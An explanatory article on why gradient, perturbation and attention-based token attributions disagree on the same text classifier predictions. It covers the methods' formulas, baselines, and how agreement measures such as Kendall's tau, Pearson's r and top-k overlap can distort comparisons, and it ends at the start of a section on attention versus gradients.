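# Disagreement among gradient, perturbation and attention attributions on the same text predictions

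## What a token attribution is and how it is computed

A token attribution is a list of scores for how much each token in a text contributed to one prediction. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark that the model reads as one unit. For example, suppose a sentiment classifier labels the sentence "The film is not bad" positive, with a probability of 0.80. Someone who has to act on that label may want to know which words led to it. Perhaps "not" reversed the effect of "bad", or perhaps the model responded to "film" for no good reason.

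Most attribution methods used on text belong to one of three families. Attention methods use the attention weights that the model computes while processing the text as scores. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as a token's numerical representation changes. Perturbation methods remove or mask tokens and record how the output changes. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) found that attribution methods often disagree on the same prediction of the same model.

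Gradient methods came from image classification, where Simonyan and colleagues mapped the pixels that mattered to a label in 2013. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applied the same derivative to words. Word removal also has a precursor in image work, where patches of the image were covered. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the idea to words, phrases and the hidden units of text models. Attention began as a component of translation systems, and *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019) noted that visualizing the weights may be especially relevant in translation because they link output words to input words.

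### The model and its output

A model cannot compute with words directly, so it first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the embeddings of a sentence of $n$ tokens and $f(x)$ for the classifier output under study. This output is a single number: the probability of the class "positive", or the raw score for that class before the model converts its scores into probabilities. An attribution is then a vector

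$$a = (a_1, \dots, a_n), \qquad a_i \in \mathbb{R},$$

which is also the definition that Sun (2026) gives in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. With most methods a positive score means that the token raised the output and a negative score that it lowered the output. Some methods give magnitudes only. Language models that write text fit the same scheme, with the probability of a generated token in place of the class probability, and Sun lists several recent adaptations of this kind.

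Recurrent models and transformers are both common in the literature. A recurrent model reads the tokens in order and keeps a running summary, the hidden state. At each step, it computes the new state $h_t$ from the embedding $x_t$ and the previous state $h_{t-1}$. The usual version is the LSTM (long short-term memory), often in a bidirectional form that reads the sentence in both directions. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which recomputes the representation of every token as a weighted sum over all the tokens, followed by a non-linear transformation. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared attribution methods on one model of each type, a bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT, a small version of the transformer BERT.

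### Attention weights

A recurrent classifier with attention does not pass its last hidden state straight to the output. It takes a weighted average of all the hidden states. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, write the mechanism as

$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(\phi(h, Q)), \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha).$$

Here $\phi$ is a small learned function that scores each hidden state against a query $Q$ (in question answering, the question). Softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights $\alpha_t$ that add up to 1. The output layer, with parameters $\theta$ and activation function $\sigma$, receives only $h_\alpha$, the average of the hidden states under these weights. Using the weights as an attribution requires no extra computation, since the model has already computed them, but they measure only how much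 of $h_\alpha$ came from each position.

However, an attention weight applies to the hidden state at a position, which can also carry information from other tokens. The hidden state at "bad" includes information from "not", so a large weight there may reflect either word. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) add in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a token can also influence an LSTM's output through the memory cell and the recurrent state, which attention weights don't capture. Neely and colleagues acknowledge the problem but use their LSTM's raw attention weights because methods for tracing hidden states back to tokens were only just emerging.

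Attention weights are much harder to read as token scores in a transformer. Each attention head (a unit that computes its own set of weights) in each layer has a full table of weights, from every token to every token. The small model that Abnar and Zuidema trained for *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) had 6 layers of 8 heads, so a ten-token input produces 4,800 weights and no obvious single score per token. Each layer also mixes the tokens' representations, so the weights in upper layers apply to vectors that each contain some information from the whole sentence. In the upper layers of their model, Abnar and Zuidema found fairly uniform weights with no pattern they could interpret.

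Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. It first averages the heads in layer $l$ to get one matrix $W^{(l)}$. It then allows for the residual connection, the path by which each layer adds its own input to its output, and multiplies the resulting matrices:

$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A} = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}.$$

To compute an entry of $\tilde{A}$, multiply the weights along each path from one input token to one position in the top layer, then add up these products over all such paths. BERT-type classifiers derive the label from a special classification token, so the row of $\tilde{A}$ for that token contains the attribution scores.

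Suppose a model has two layers and its input is one word and the classification token. In the top layer, after the residual correction, the classification token takes 0.7 of its vector from its own position and 0.3 from the word's position. In the layer below, the classification token's position takes 0.4 from the word, and the word's position takes 0.7 from the word. The word's score is then $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.49$.

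Rollout assumes that token identities combine linearly, in proportions set by the attention weights. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of the exact evolution of the hidden states. The scores also do not depend on the class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image transformers. For "The film is not bad", rollout gives each token the same score for "positive" as for "negative", and no score can fall below zero. In models that process text strictly from left to right, early tokens are visible to more positions and receive more weight, so Abnar and Zuidema recommend an extra normalisation for these models. They also proposed attention flow, a slower alternative that treats the weights as capacities in a network of pipes and computes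 the maximum flow from each token.

### Gradients

Close to the actual input, a smooth function is nearly linear. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* uses this to approximate the class score as $f(x) \approx w^\top x + b$, where $w$ is the derivative of the score with respect to the embedding, and takes the size of $w$ as the measure of importance. Since the derivative has as many coordinates as the embedding, a practitioner has to collapse them into one score per token, for instance by taking the length of the vector:

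$$a_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert.$$

This plain gradient measures how much the output would change if the embedding of "bad" changed slightly, not what would happen without the word.

Gradient times input brings in the embedding itself:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a linear model, gradient times input is exactly weight times value, the token's true share of the output. For other models it is only the first term of an approximation. Jain and Wallace's gradient measure is a version of this method. They represent each word as a vector with a single 1 in that word's position, differentiate the output with respect to that 1, and take the absolute value. By the chain rule, the derivative equals the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient at the embedding. They also hold the attention weights fixed while differentiating,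 so their scores omit any effect a word has through changes in those weights.

Gradients can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the input with random noise $\epsilon$ added to the embeddings:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[\frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

The user chooses the noise level $\sigma$. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. The common variant that averages absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

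All of these gradient-based scores can miss an input's contribution where the output is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, even though $x$ is responsible for the entire output. Much the same can happen when a classifier is already certain of its label.

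Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference input $x'$, the baseline, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \beta (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\beta.$$

In the example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Multiplying its average, 1/2, by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Integrated Gradients thus divides the difference between the baseline output and the actual output among the tokens. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. With text, the intermediate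 points are blends of embeddings that don't correspond to any actual sentence.

DeepLIFT gets around flat regions in a single backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on a reference input and on the actual input and note how far the activation of each neuron differs between the two runs. Write $\Delta x$ for such a difference in an input and $\Delta t$ for the difference in the output. The method assigns contributions $C$ that satisfy

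$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t, \qquad m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}}{\Delta x_i}.$$

The multiplier $m$ acts like a derivative, but over a finite step. Multipliers chain from layer to layer as derivatives do, so if a neuron feeds several others, its multiplier is the sum of the products along each route. Under the Rescale rule, the multiplier of a non-linear unit is its change in output divided by its change in input. In the flat-function example this gives a multiplier of 1/2 over a step of 2, so the contribution is again 1. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative influences separately. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced it because Rescale can go wrong on an operation such as the minimum of two inputs, where it assigns the whole contribution to one of them.

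### Removing words

Leave-one-out is the perturbation method that most people would think of first. Take out one token, run the model again, and record the difference:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the input without token $i$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of "positive" for "The film is not bad" falls from 0.80 to 0.10 without "not" and to 0.40 without "bad". The scores are 0.70 and 0.40. Jain and Wallace compare the whole distribution over classes before and after removal, using half the sum of the absolute changes, so their scores have no sign. The method needs one extra run of the model per token.

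Removing one token at a time can also miss words that matter to the prediction. A review may contain both "superb" and "wonderful", either of which would be enough for a confident positive label. Removing one changes nothing because the other remains, so both words score zero. Shrikumar and colleagues construct a small network that behaves this way. The other perturbation methods remove several tokens at a time.

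Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier without access to its internals. It describes each altered copy of the text by a vector $z'$ of ones and zeros, for words present and absent. The procedure is to draw many such vectors at random, build the corresponding texts $z$, run the model on them, and fit a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ to the outputs by minimising

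$$\sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The kernel $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the input text, with $D$ as the cosine distance for text. The original version of the method also caps the number of words with non-zero weights to keep the result readable. The fitted coefficients are the attribution, and they define the simple weighted sum that best imitates the model on texts near this one. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no linear model that fits well if the classifier is highly non-linear even in that neighbourhood. Neely and colleagues used 1,000 masked samples for each linear model.

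Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For text the players are tokens. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of token $i$ is its average effect on the output over all orders in which tokens could be added:

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

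where $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$.

In the same invented example, "The film is" now stays in place and only "not" and "bad" are players. The output is 0.50 with neither word, 0.40 with "not" alone, 0.10 with "bad" alone and 0.80 with both. Adding "not" changes the output by −0.10 if it is added first and by +0.70 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. For "bad", the changes are −0.40 and +0.40, so its value is zero. The scores sum to 0.30, the difference between 0.80 and 0.50. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that, for a given definition of absence, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: they account for the full output, they give nothing to features missing from the input, and a token's score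 never falls if the model changes so that the token contributes more.

The drawback is cost. A 20-token sentence has over a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee gave the name SHAP to a group of approximations, and their KernelSHAP reuses the regression from LIME with a different kernel and no penalty on complexity. A copy that keeps $k$ of the $n$ tokens gets the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n - k)}.$$

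For four tokens, the weight is 0.25 for copies with one or three tokens and 0.125 for copies with two. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the linear model must match the real one exactly on both. If the linear model is fitted to all possible copies, its coefficients are the Shapley values, and fitting it to a sample of copies gives an estimate of them. Partition SHAP, a later addition to Lundberg's software, reduces computation by arranging the tokens in a tree of nested groups, usually of neighbouring words, and dividing the credit among groups before dividing it within them. The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped players.

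Two more approximations of Shapley values use the network's internals. Grad-SHAP averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from a distribution. Deep-SHAP does the same with DeepLIFT, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes. Despite their names, both work as gradient methods, and they approximate Shapley values only under simplifying assumptions.

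### What counts as an absent word

Many of these formulas compare the sentence with a version in which something is missing. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the need for this to ordinary judgements of blame, where people implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For an image classifier a black picture is a natural baseline, since it is a valid input and shows no object. Text has no such natural blank. The main candidates are:

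- Delete the token. The remaining words close up and every later word shifts by one position. "The film is bad" is a perfectly good sentence, but it has the opposite meaning.
- Put in a placeholder. Neely and colleagues use the padding token, whose normal job is to fill out short inputs to a common length. Abnar and Zuidema use the token for unknown words.
- Set the embedding to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this while conceding that a zero vector is not a valid text input. They argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings, so that zero is the limit of unimportance.
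- Average over substitutes. Lundberg and Lee define absence as not knowing the word, and take the expected output given the words that remain. In "The film is ___ bad" the gap might hold "very", "so" or "not".

For the last option, one can draw substitutes without regard to context or draw only those that fit the rest of the sentence. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent of one another, which words in a sentence rarely are. None of the options is clearly correct, and the choice affects the scores.

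Attention weights and plain gradients need no baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues regard this as a limitation of plain gradients, because a gradient describes the output only at one point and not over a range of inputs. They add that gradient times input uses an all-zero input as its baseline, although users rarely state this.

### Faithful and plausible

An attribution is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. It is plausible if it convinces a human reader, even if it is unfaithful. For "The film is not bad", high scores on "not" and "bad" are plausible, but they are unfaithful if the model relies on "film" and labels nearly every sentence containing it as positive.

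Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason for suspicion. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human ratings as a test of faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

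Testing whether explanations help people make better decisions also doesn't show whether the highlighted tokens influenced the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the prediction.

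An attribution can also be faithful but implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one message, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. The training data supported these scores, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

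## How agreement between two attributions is measured

Two attributions of the same prediction rarely share a unit. Attention weights add up to 1, Integrated Gradients scores add up to a difference in output, and the sum of gradient vector lengths has no particular meaning. Most researchers therefore compare the order of the tokens instead of the values, or only which tokens come first. The same two attributions can seem to agree well or not at all, depending on these choices.

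This example compares two invented attributions of "The film is not bad". Attribution A uses the earlier leave-one-out scores for "not" and "bad". Attribution B ranks "film" first and gives "bad" a negative score. Each word's rank depends on the absolute value of its score.

| Token | Score in A | Rank in A | Score in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | 4 | 0.03 | 4 |
| film | 0.05 | 3 | 0.35 | 1 |
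| is | 0.01 | 5 | 0.01 | 5 |
| not | 0.70 | 1 | 0.20 | 3 |
| bad | 0.40 | 2 | −0.30 | 2 |

### Correlations over all the tokens

Kendall's tau starts from pairs of tokens. A pair is concordant if both attributions rank the same token higher, and discordant if they rank different tokens higher. For $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ tokens, *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) gives the formula

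$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Five tokens form ten pairs. A and B rank "not", "bad" and "film" in opposite orders, which makes three discordant pairs, and they agree on the other seven. Tau is therefore (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Tied pairs count as neither concordant nor discordant but are still included in the denominator, so two identical attributions score below 1 if they contain ties. A common variant, tau-b, corrects for this.

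Spearman's correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between a token's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

"Film" and "not" each move by two places and the other tokens keep their ranks, so the squared differences sum to 8 and $\rho$ is 0.6. Because the differences are squared, one long move lowers $\rho$ more than several short moves that add up to the same distance.

Pearson's correlation works on the scores themselves:

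$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the mean scores. It does not depend on the units, because multiplying all the scores of one attribution by a positive constant leaves $r$ unchanged. For the sizes of the scores in A and B, $r$ is 0.36.

Keeping the signs lowers tau to 0.2 and $r$ to −0.10, because "bad" now ranks lowest in B instead of second highest. Anyone who compares a signed method with attention weights, which are never negative, has to decide how to handle the signs, for instance whether to take absolute values.

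### Agreement on the top tokens

People who read an attribution often look only at the first few tokens. Krishna and colleagues therefore defined four of their six measures, which they based on interviews with data scientists, on the $k$ tokens with the largest scores regardless of sign. The simplest is feature agreement, or top-k agreement:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}.$$

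The table gives all six measures for A and B, with $k = 3$ for the first four.

| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both attributions contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | The same, but only tokens in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | The same, but only tokens with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, but only tokens with the same position and sign | 0 |
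| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over a chosen set of tokens | 0.6 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of token pairs in a chosen set that both attributions order the same way | 0.7 |

The measures therefore range from perfect agreement to none on the same pair of attributions. The last two compare a chosen set of tokens, which here is the whole sentence, but a user can restrict it to a few tokens of interest. Pairwise rank agreement is Kendall's tau on a different scale. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1, so an agreement of 0.7 corresponds to a tau of 0.4. Unrelated rankings average 0.5 in pairwise rank agreement and 0 in tau.

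Rank agreement is stricter than feature agreement because a shared token counts only if both attributions give it the same rank. If one attribution ranks its top five tokens a, b, c, d, e and another ranks its top five x, a, b, c, d, they share four tokens but none at the same rank, so feature agreement is 0.8 and rank agreement is 0. Krishna and colleagues found similar gaps for an LSTM classifier on the AG News collection of news texts, with $k = 11$. Feature agreement reached 0.61, between the plain gradient and gradient times input, while rank agreement was under 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

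*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses rank-biased overlap to compare repeated runs of SHAP methods on tabular data. This measure is a weighted average of the feature agreement at every $k$ from 1 to $n$. The weights shrink as $k$ grows, and the remaining weight goes to the full list. A and B have feature agreements of 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an overlap of 0.72 with the paper's weights. That shows less agreement than it seems to, because 0.41 of it comes from the full list, on which any two attributions agree by definition.

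### Kendall's tau or Pearson's r

Kendall's tau gives every pair of tokens the same weight, including pairs in which neither token matters. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, consider this a reason to abandon it. Their toy example is the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." with a score for each of its seven tokens:

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great. |
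|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method | .01 | .02 | .03 | .04 | .05 | .06 | 1.00 |
| Second method | .06 | .05 | .04 | .03 | .02 | .01 | .80 |

Both methods give "great." nearly all of the attribution. They rank the first six tokens in opposite orders, which makes 15 of the 21 pairs discordant. Only the six pairs that include "great." are concordant, so tau is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43, while Pearson's $r$ is 0.99. A user who wanted to know why the model called the sentence positive would get the same answer from either attribution, even though the negative tau indicates disagreement.

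Neely and colleagues give a real example from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with DistilBERT as the classifier. The heatmaps from the different methods look roughly alike, and all the methods except Integrated Gradients highlight the word "technically" as important, yet the average tau across the methods is 0.01. Their other example comes from MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. There the methods highlight different words, but the average tau is slightly higher, at 0.05. These are only two examples, and "roughly alike" is a judgement by eye, but they show that tau can be near zero whether the heatmaps look similar or different.

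However, a single high-scoring token can be enough to make Pearson's $r$ high. In the toy example, $r$ is 0.99, but without "great." the other six tokens have an $r$ of exactly −1. Such a token can also hide real disagreement. Suppose both methods give "great." a score of 1.00, one gives 0.30 to "old", the other gives 0.30 to "Rashomon", and all other scores are zero. The methods disagree completely about the second most important word, but $r$ is still 0.89. If the dominant token is a full stop or a special marker, $r$ can be high even though the methods agree on none of the actual words.

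*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) rejects Pearson's $r$ for a similar reason in a different setting, the comparison of two models' outputs. If two independent classifiers are both nearly always right on data with two equally common classes, their outputs form two tight clusters, one per class. The distance between the clusters pushes $r$ towards 1 even though the models' outputs are uncorrelated within each class. Kendall's tau would average only 0.5. With attributions, the dominant token acts as one cluster and the remaining tokens as the other.

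Hwang and colleagues report a related problem with comparing magnitudes. When they repeated the same SHAP computation, the top-ranked features, sometimes including the first, could change even when the distance between the two lists of scores was small. This matters if people read attributions as ranked lists. Pearson's $r$ also assumes that one method's scores are roughly a linear function of the other's. If one method returned the squares of another's positive scores, the rankings would be identical, but $r$ would generally be below 1.

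Kendall's tau is too sensitive to the order of unimportant tokens, and Pearson's $r$ depends too much on the largest score. It would be sensible to report both, along with top-k agreement, which at least covers the tokens a user will see.

### How the choice of k changes the result

Top-k agreement avoids the noise among unimportant tokens, but it depends on the choice of $k$. For A and B, the agreement is 0 at $k = 1$, 0.5 at $k = 2$ and 1 at $k = 3$. Jain and Wallace thought that attention and other methods might agree only on the top tokens, but saw no obvious way to define $k$ or to correlate two sets that contain different tokens. Neely and colleagues also consider it difficult to choose $k$ systematically across models and datasets.

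Part of the agreement comes from chance. Two random selections of $k$ tokens out of $n$ have an average feature agreement of $k/n$. Krishna and colleagues set $k$ to a quarter of the average text length on AG News, so random attributions would score about 0.25. A simple correction is

$$\frac{\text{feature agreement} - k/n}{1 - k/n},$$

which is 0 for chance and 1 for identical sets. (It equals Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters.) The best result on AG News, 0.61, becomes 0.48. For rank agreement the chance level is only $1/n$, or about 0.02 for texts of this length, so a value just under 0.1 is poor but still better than random.

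When $k$ is more than half of $n$, some overlap is inevitable. Krishna and colleagues use one dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features. With $k = 5$, any two attributions share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and with $k = 7$ it is always 1. Rank agreement on the same data fell as $k$ increased. A researcher could therefore report that agreement rises or falls with $k$, depending on the measure.

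A fixed $k$ also treats short and long texts differently. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) compares six attribution methods on sentence pairs, using a DistilBERT model that classifies how the second sentence relates to the first. The inputs had between 5 and 113 tokens, with an average of 21. With $k = 4$, the chance level of feature agreement is 0.80 for the shortest input and 0.04 for the longest, so an average over the dataset combines scores with very different chance levels.

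Kamp and colleagues let each attribution determine its own $k$. They go through the scores in sentence order and select a token if its score is

1. higher than the scores of both neighbouring tokens, and
2. higher than the mean score of the sentence.

The number of selected tokens is the "dynamic k" for that method and that sentence. In attribution A, only "not" is selected. "Film" is a local peak, but its score is below the mean of 0.24. "Bad" has the second highest score, but it is next to "not", which scores higher. Kamp and colleagues exclude such neighbours deliberately, because adjacent high scores often belong to one signal, such as the phrase "a man in a suit". They acknowledge that isolated peaks may not match the way people group words, and comparing attributions by phrase is the natural next step.

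On average, the procedure selected 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while human annotators had highlighted about 4. To measure agreement, Kamp and colleagues score each token by the share of methods that select it, then average these scores over the tokens that at least one method selects. For two methods that always select something, the average cannot fall below 0.5, because a token that only one of them selects still scores 0.5. The same partial overlap therefore scores higher on this scale than on feature agreement.

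Compared with a fixed $k$ of 4, dynamic $k$ brought Integrated Gradients and gradient times input slightly closer to the other methods. In scores summed over pairs of methods, gradient times input gained 0.10 over $k = 1$, 0.02 over $k = 4$ and 0.01 over $k = 5$. Integrated Gradients never gained more than 0.04, and neither method gained anything over a fixed $k$ above 5. Some of the improvement may come from selecting more tokens, since two sets of seven tokens out of 21 overlap more by chance than two sets of four. Dynamic $k$ is useful for choosing what to show a reader when no human annotations exist, but most of the disagreement remains.

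Many researchers still fix $k$. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) uses the top 20 tokens to compare five methods on medical abstracts. In preliminary checks, values of 5 and 10 made the results more variable, while values of 50 and 100 added particles and other function words but hardly changed how the methods compared. The paper measures agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two sets combined. If two methods share 10 of their top 20 tokens, feature agreement is 0.50 but the Jaccard index is 10/30, or 0.33. Scores from papers that use different measures are therefore not comparable without a conversion.

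### Words and word pieces

All of these measures require the two attributions to score the same units, but attributions for text don't always do so. A tokenizer might split a rare word such as "unbelievable" into three tokens, "un", "believ" and "able". Gradient and attention methods score each token, while LIME usually scores whole words.

Comparing scores for word pieces with scores for whole words requires converting one kind into the other, which can change the ranking. Suppose a word is split into three pieces with scores of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.15, and the next word is a single token with a score of 0.30. Adding the piece scores gives the split word 0.45 and ranks it first, while taking their mean (0.15) or maximum (0.20) ranks it second. Adding is the natural choice for Integrated Gradients because the word scores then still sum to the difference in output, but this reason doesn't apply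 to scores based on the length of a gradient vector. In the other direction, copying a word's score to all its pieces creates ties, and dividing the score among them pushes long words down the ranking.

*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) may show what happens when the units differ. It used one transformer for English posts and another for posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and compared four attribution methods: LIME, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, and attention weights from the last layer. Attention and gradient times input agreed most, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.45. Integrated Gradients agreed moderately with both. LIME's correlations with the other three were close to zero or negative.

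Qureshi and colleagues say this is because LIME scores whole words. In their examples, the other methods often highlight fragments inside a compound slur, while LIME often misses parts of it. The explanation is plausible, especially for Hinglish, where inconsistent spelling probably leads to many word pieces. But they did not test it, for instance by merging the pieces into words and recomputing tau. They do merge the pieces when they compare attributions with the words human annotators marked.

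Noise could also explain LIME's negative values in the hate-speech study. Qureshi and colleagues limited LIME to 128 masked samples per text to save time, and a linear model fitted to so few samples can be noisy. Neely and colleagues used 1,000 samples and masked tokens, so that LIME scored the same units as the other methods. On DistilBERT, LIME's average tau with the other methods was between 0 and 0.29 on every dataset. Different units may explain the negative values in the hate-speech study, but they can't be the only reason LIME agrees poorly with other methods.

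This problem is avoidable. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who finds that two attributions disagree first check whether both use the same units and explain the same output number. For example, one method may be explaining the probability of a class and the other its raw score.

### How much of a low correlation comes from the measure

In principle the measure alone can produce a very low tau. Suppose two methods agree on the $m$ most important tokens and their order, and rank the remaining tokens at random. The expected tau is

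$$1 - \frac{(n-m)(n-m-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Sentences in Jain and Wallace's version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2, average 19 tokens, and IMDb film reviews average 179. With three important tokens, the formula gives a tau of 0.30 for the average sentence and 0.03 for the average review. Tau can therefore be near zero on a long text even when two attributions agree completely on the important tokens.

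Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant tokens may add noise and lower tau, but argue that noise should lower all the correlations equally. They found instead that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed considerably better with each other than either did with attention. Attention also agreed much better with leave-one-out in a simpler model that processes each word separately. This is a good argument against noise as the whole explanation, provided that the unimportant tokens are about equally noisy under each method. That assumption may not hold, since two methods could share a pattern in their small scores.

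Jukić and colleagues computed both coefficients on the same attributions for a bidirectional LSTM and for DistilBERT, using the full test sets of four classification datasets and five training runs per model. They compared DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP, and left out LIME because it would have taken too long. The table shows the averages over all six pairs of methods. SUBJ contains subjective and objective sentences about films, and TREC contains questions.

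| Dataset | LSTM, tau | LSTM, r | DistilBERT, tau | DistilBERT, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | .52 | .66 | .18 | .31 |
| SST | .50 | .65 | .15 | .28 |
| TREC | .37 | .52 | .18 | .35 |
| IMDb | .47 | .72 | .18 | .36 |

Pearson's $r$ is higher than tau in every row. Jukić and colleagues conclude that small differences between tokens of about equal importance lowered tau, and that $r$ is the better estimate of agreement. The gap is sometimes large. For Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP on the LSTM, tau is 0.68 on IMDb and $r$ is 0.94, so the two methods give nearly the same scores and differ mostly in how they order tokens with similar scores.

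But a higher $r$ does not by itself show that tau is misleading, because the two coefficients are on different scales. For two normally distributed variables, statisticians have long known that

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r,$$

so an $r$ of 0.50 goes with a tau of 0.33 without any dominant token or noisy tail. Attribution scores are not normally distributed, and the table contains averages, so this is only a rough yardstick. Still, it turns the DistilBERT values of $r$ into taus of 0.18 to 0.23, and the observed ones are 0.15 to 0.18. Most of the difference between the two DistilBERT columns is therefore what a change of scale would produce anyway. This may be why Neely and colleagues, who also tried Spearman's and Pearson's correlations, report that the results were similar.

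Changing the coefficient does not remove the disagreement on DistilBERT. The highest average $r$ there, 0.36, means that a straight-line fit to one attribution accounts for only 13% of the variance in the other. Perfect agreement between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP on all four datasets inflates the LSTM averages. Without that pair, the average $r$ on SST drops from 0.65 to 0.58. All four methods use gradients or similar backward passes, so these figures include no comparison with attention weights or word removal.

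## Attention weights compared with gradients and word removal

The dispute about attention weights as explanations largely began in 2019, when Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients and word removal. Researchers at the time often showed the weights as a heatmap over the text and took the brightest words as the reasons for the prediction. As an example, Jain and Wallace quote the claim in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They omit the rest of the sentence, which says this holds "at least" for tasks that align inputs with outputs, such as translation or summarization, neither of which they tested.

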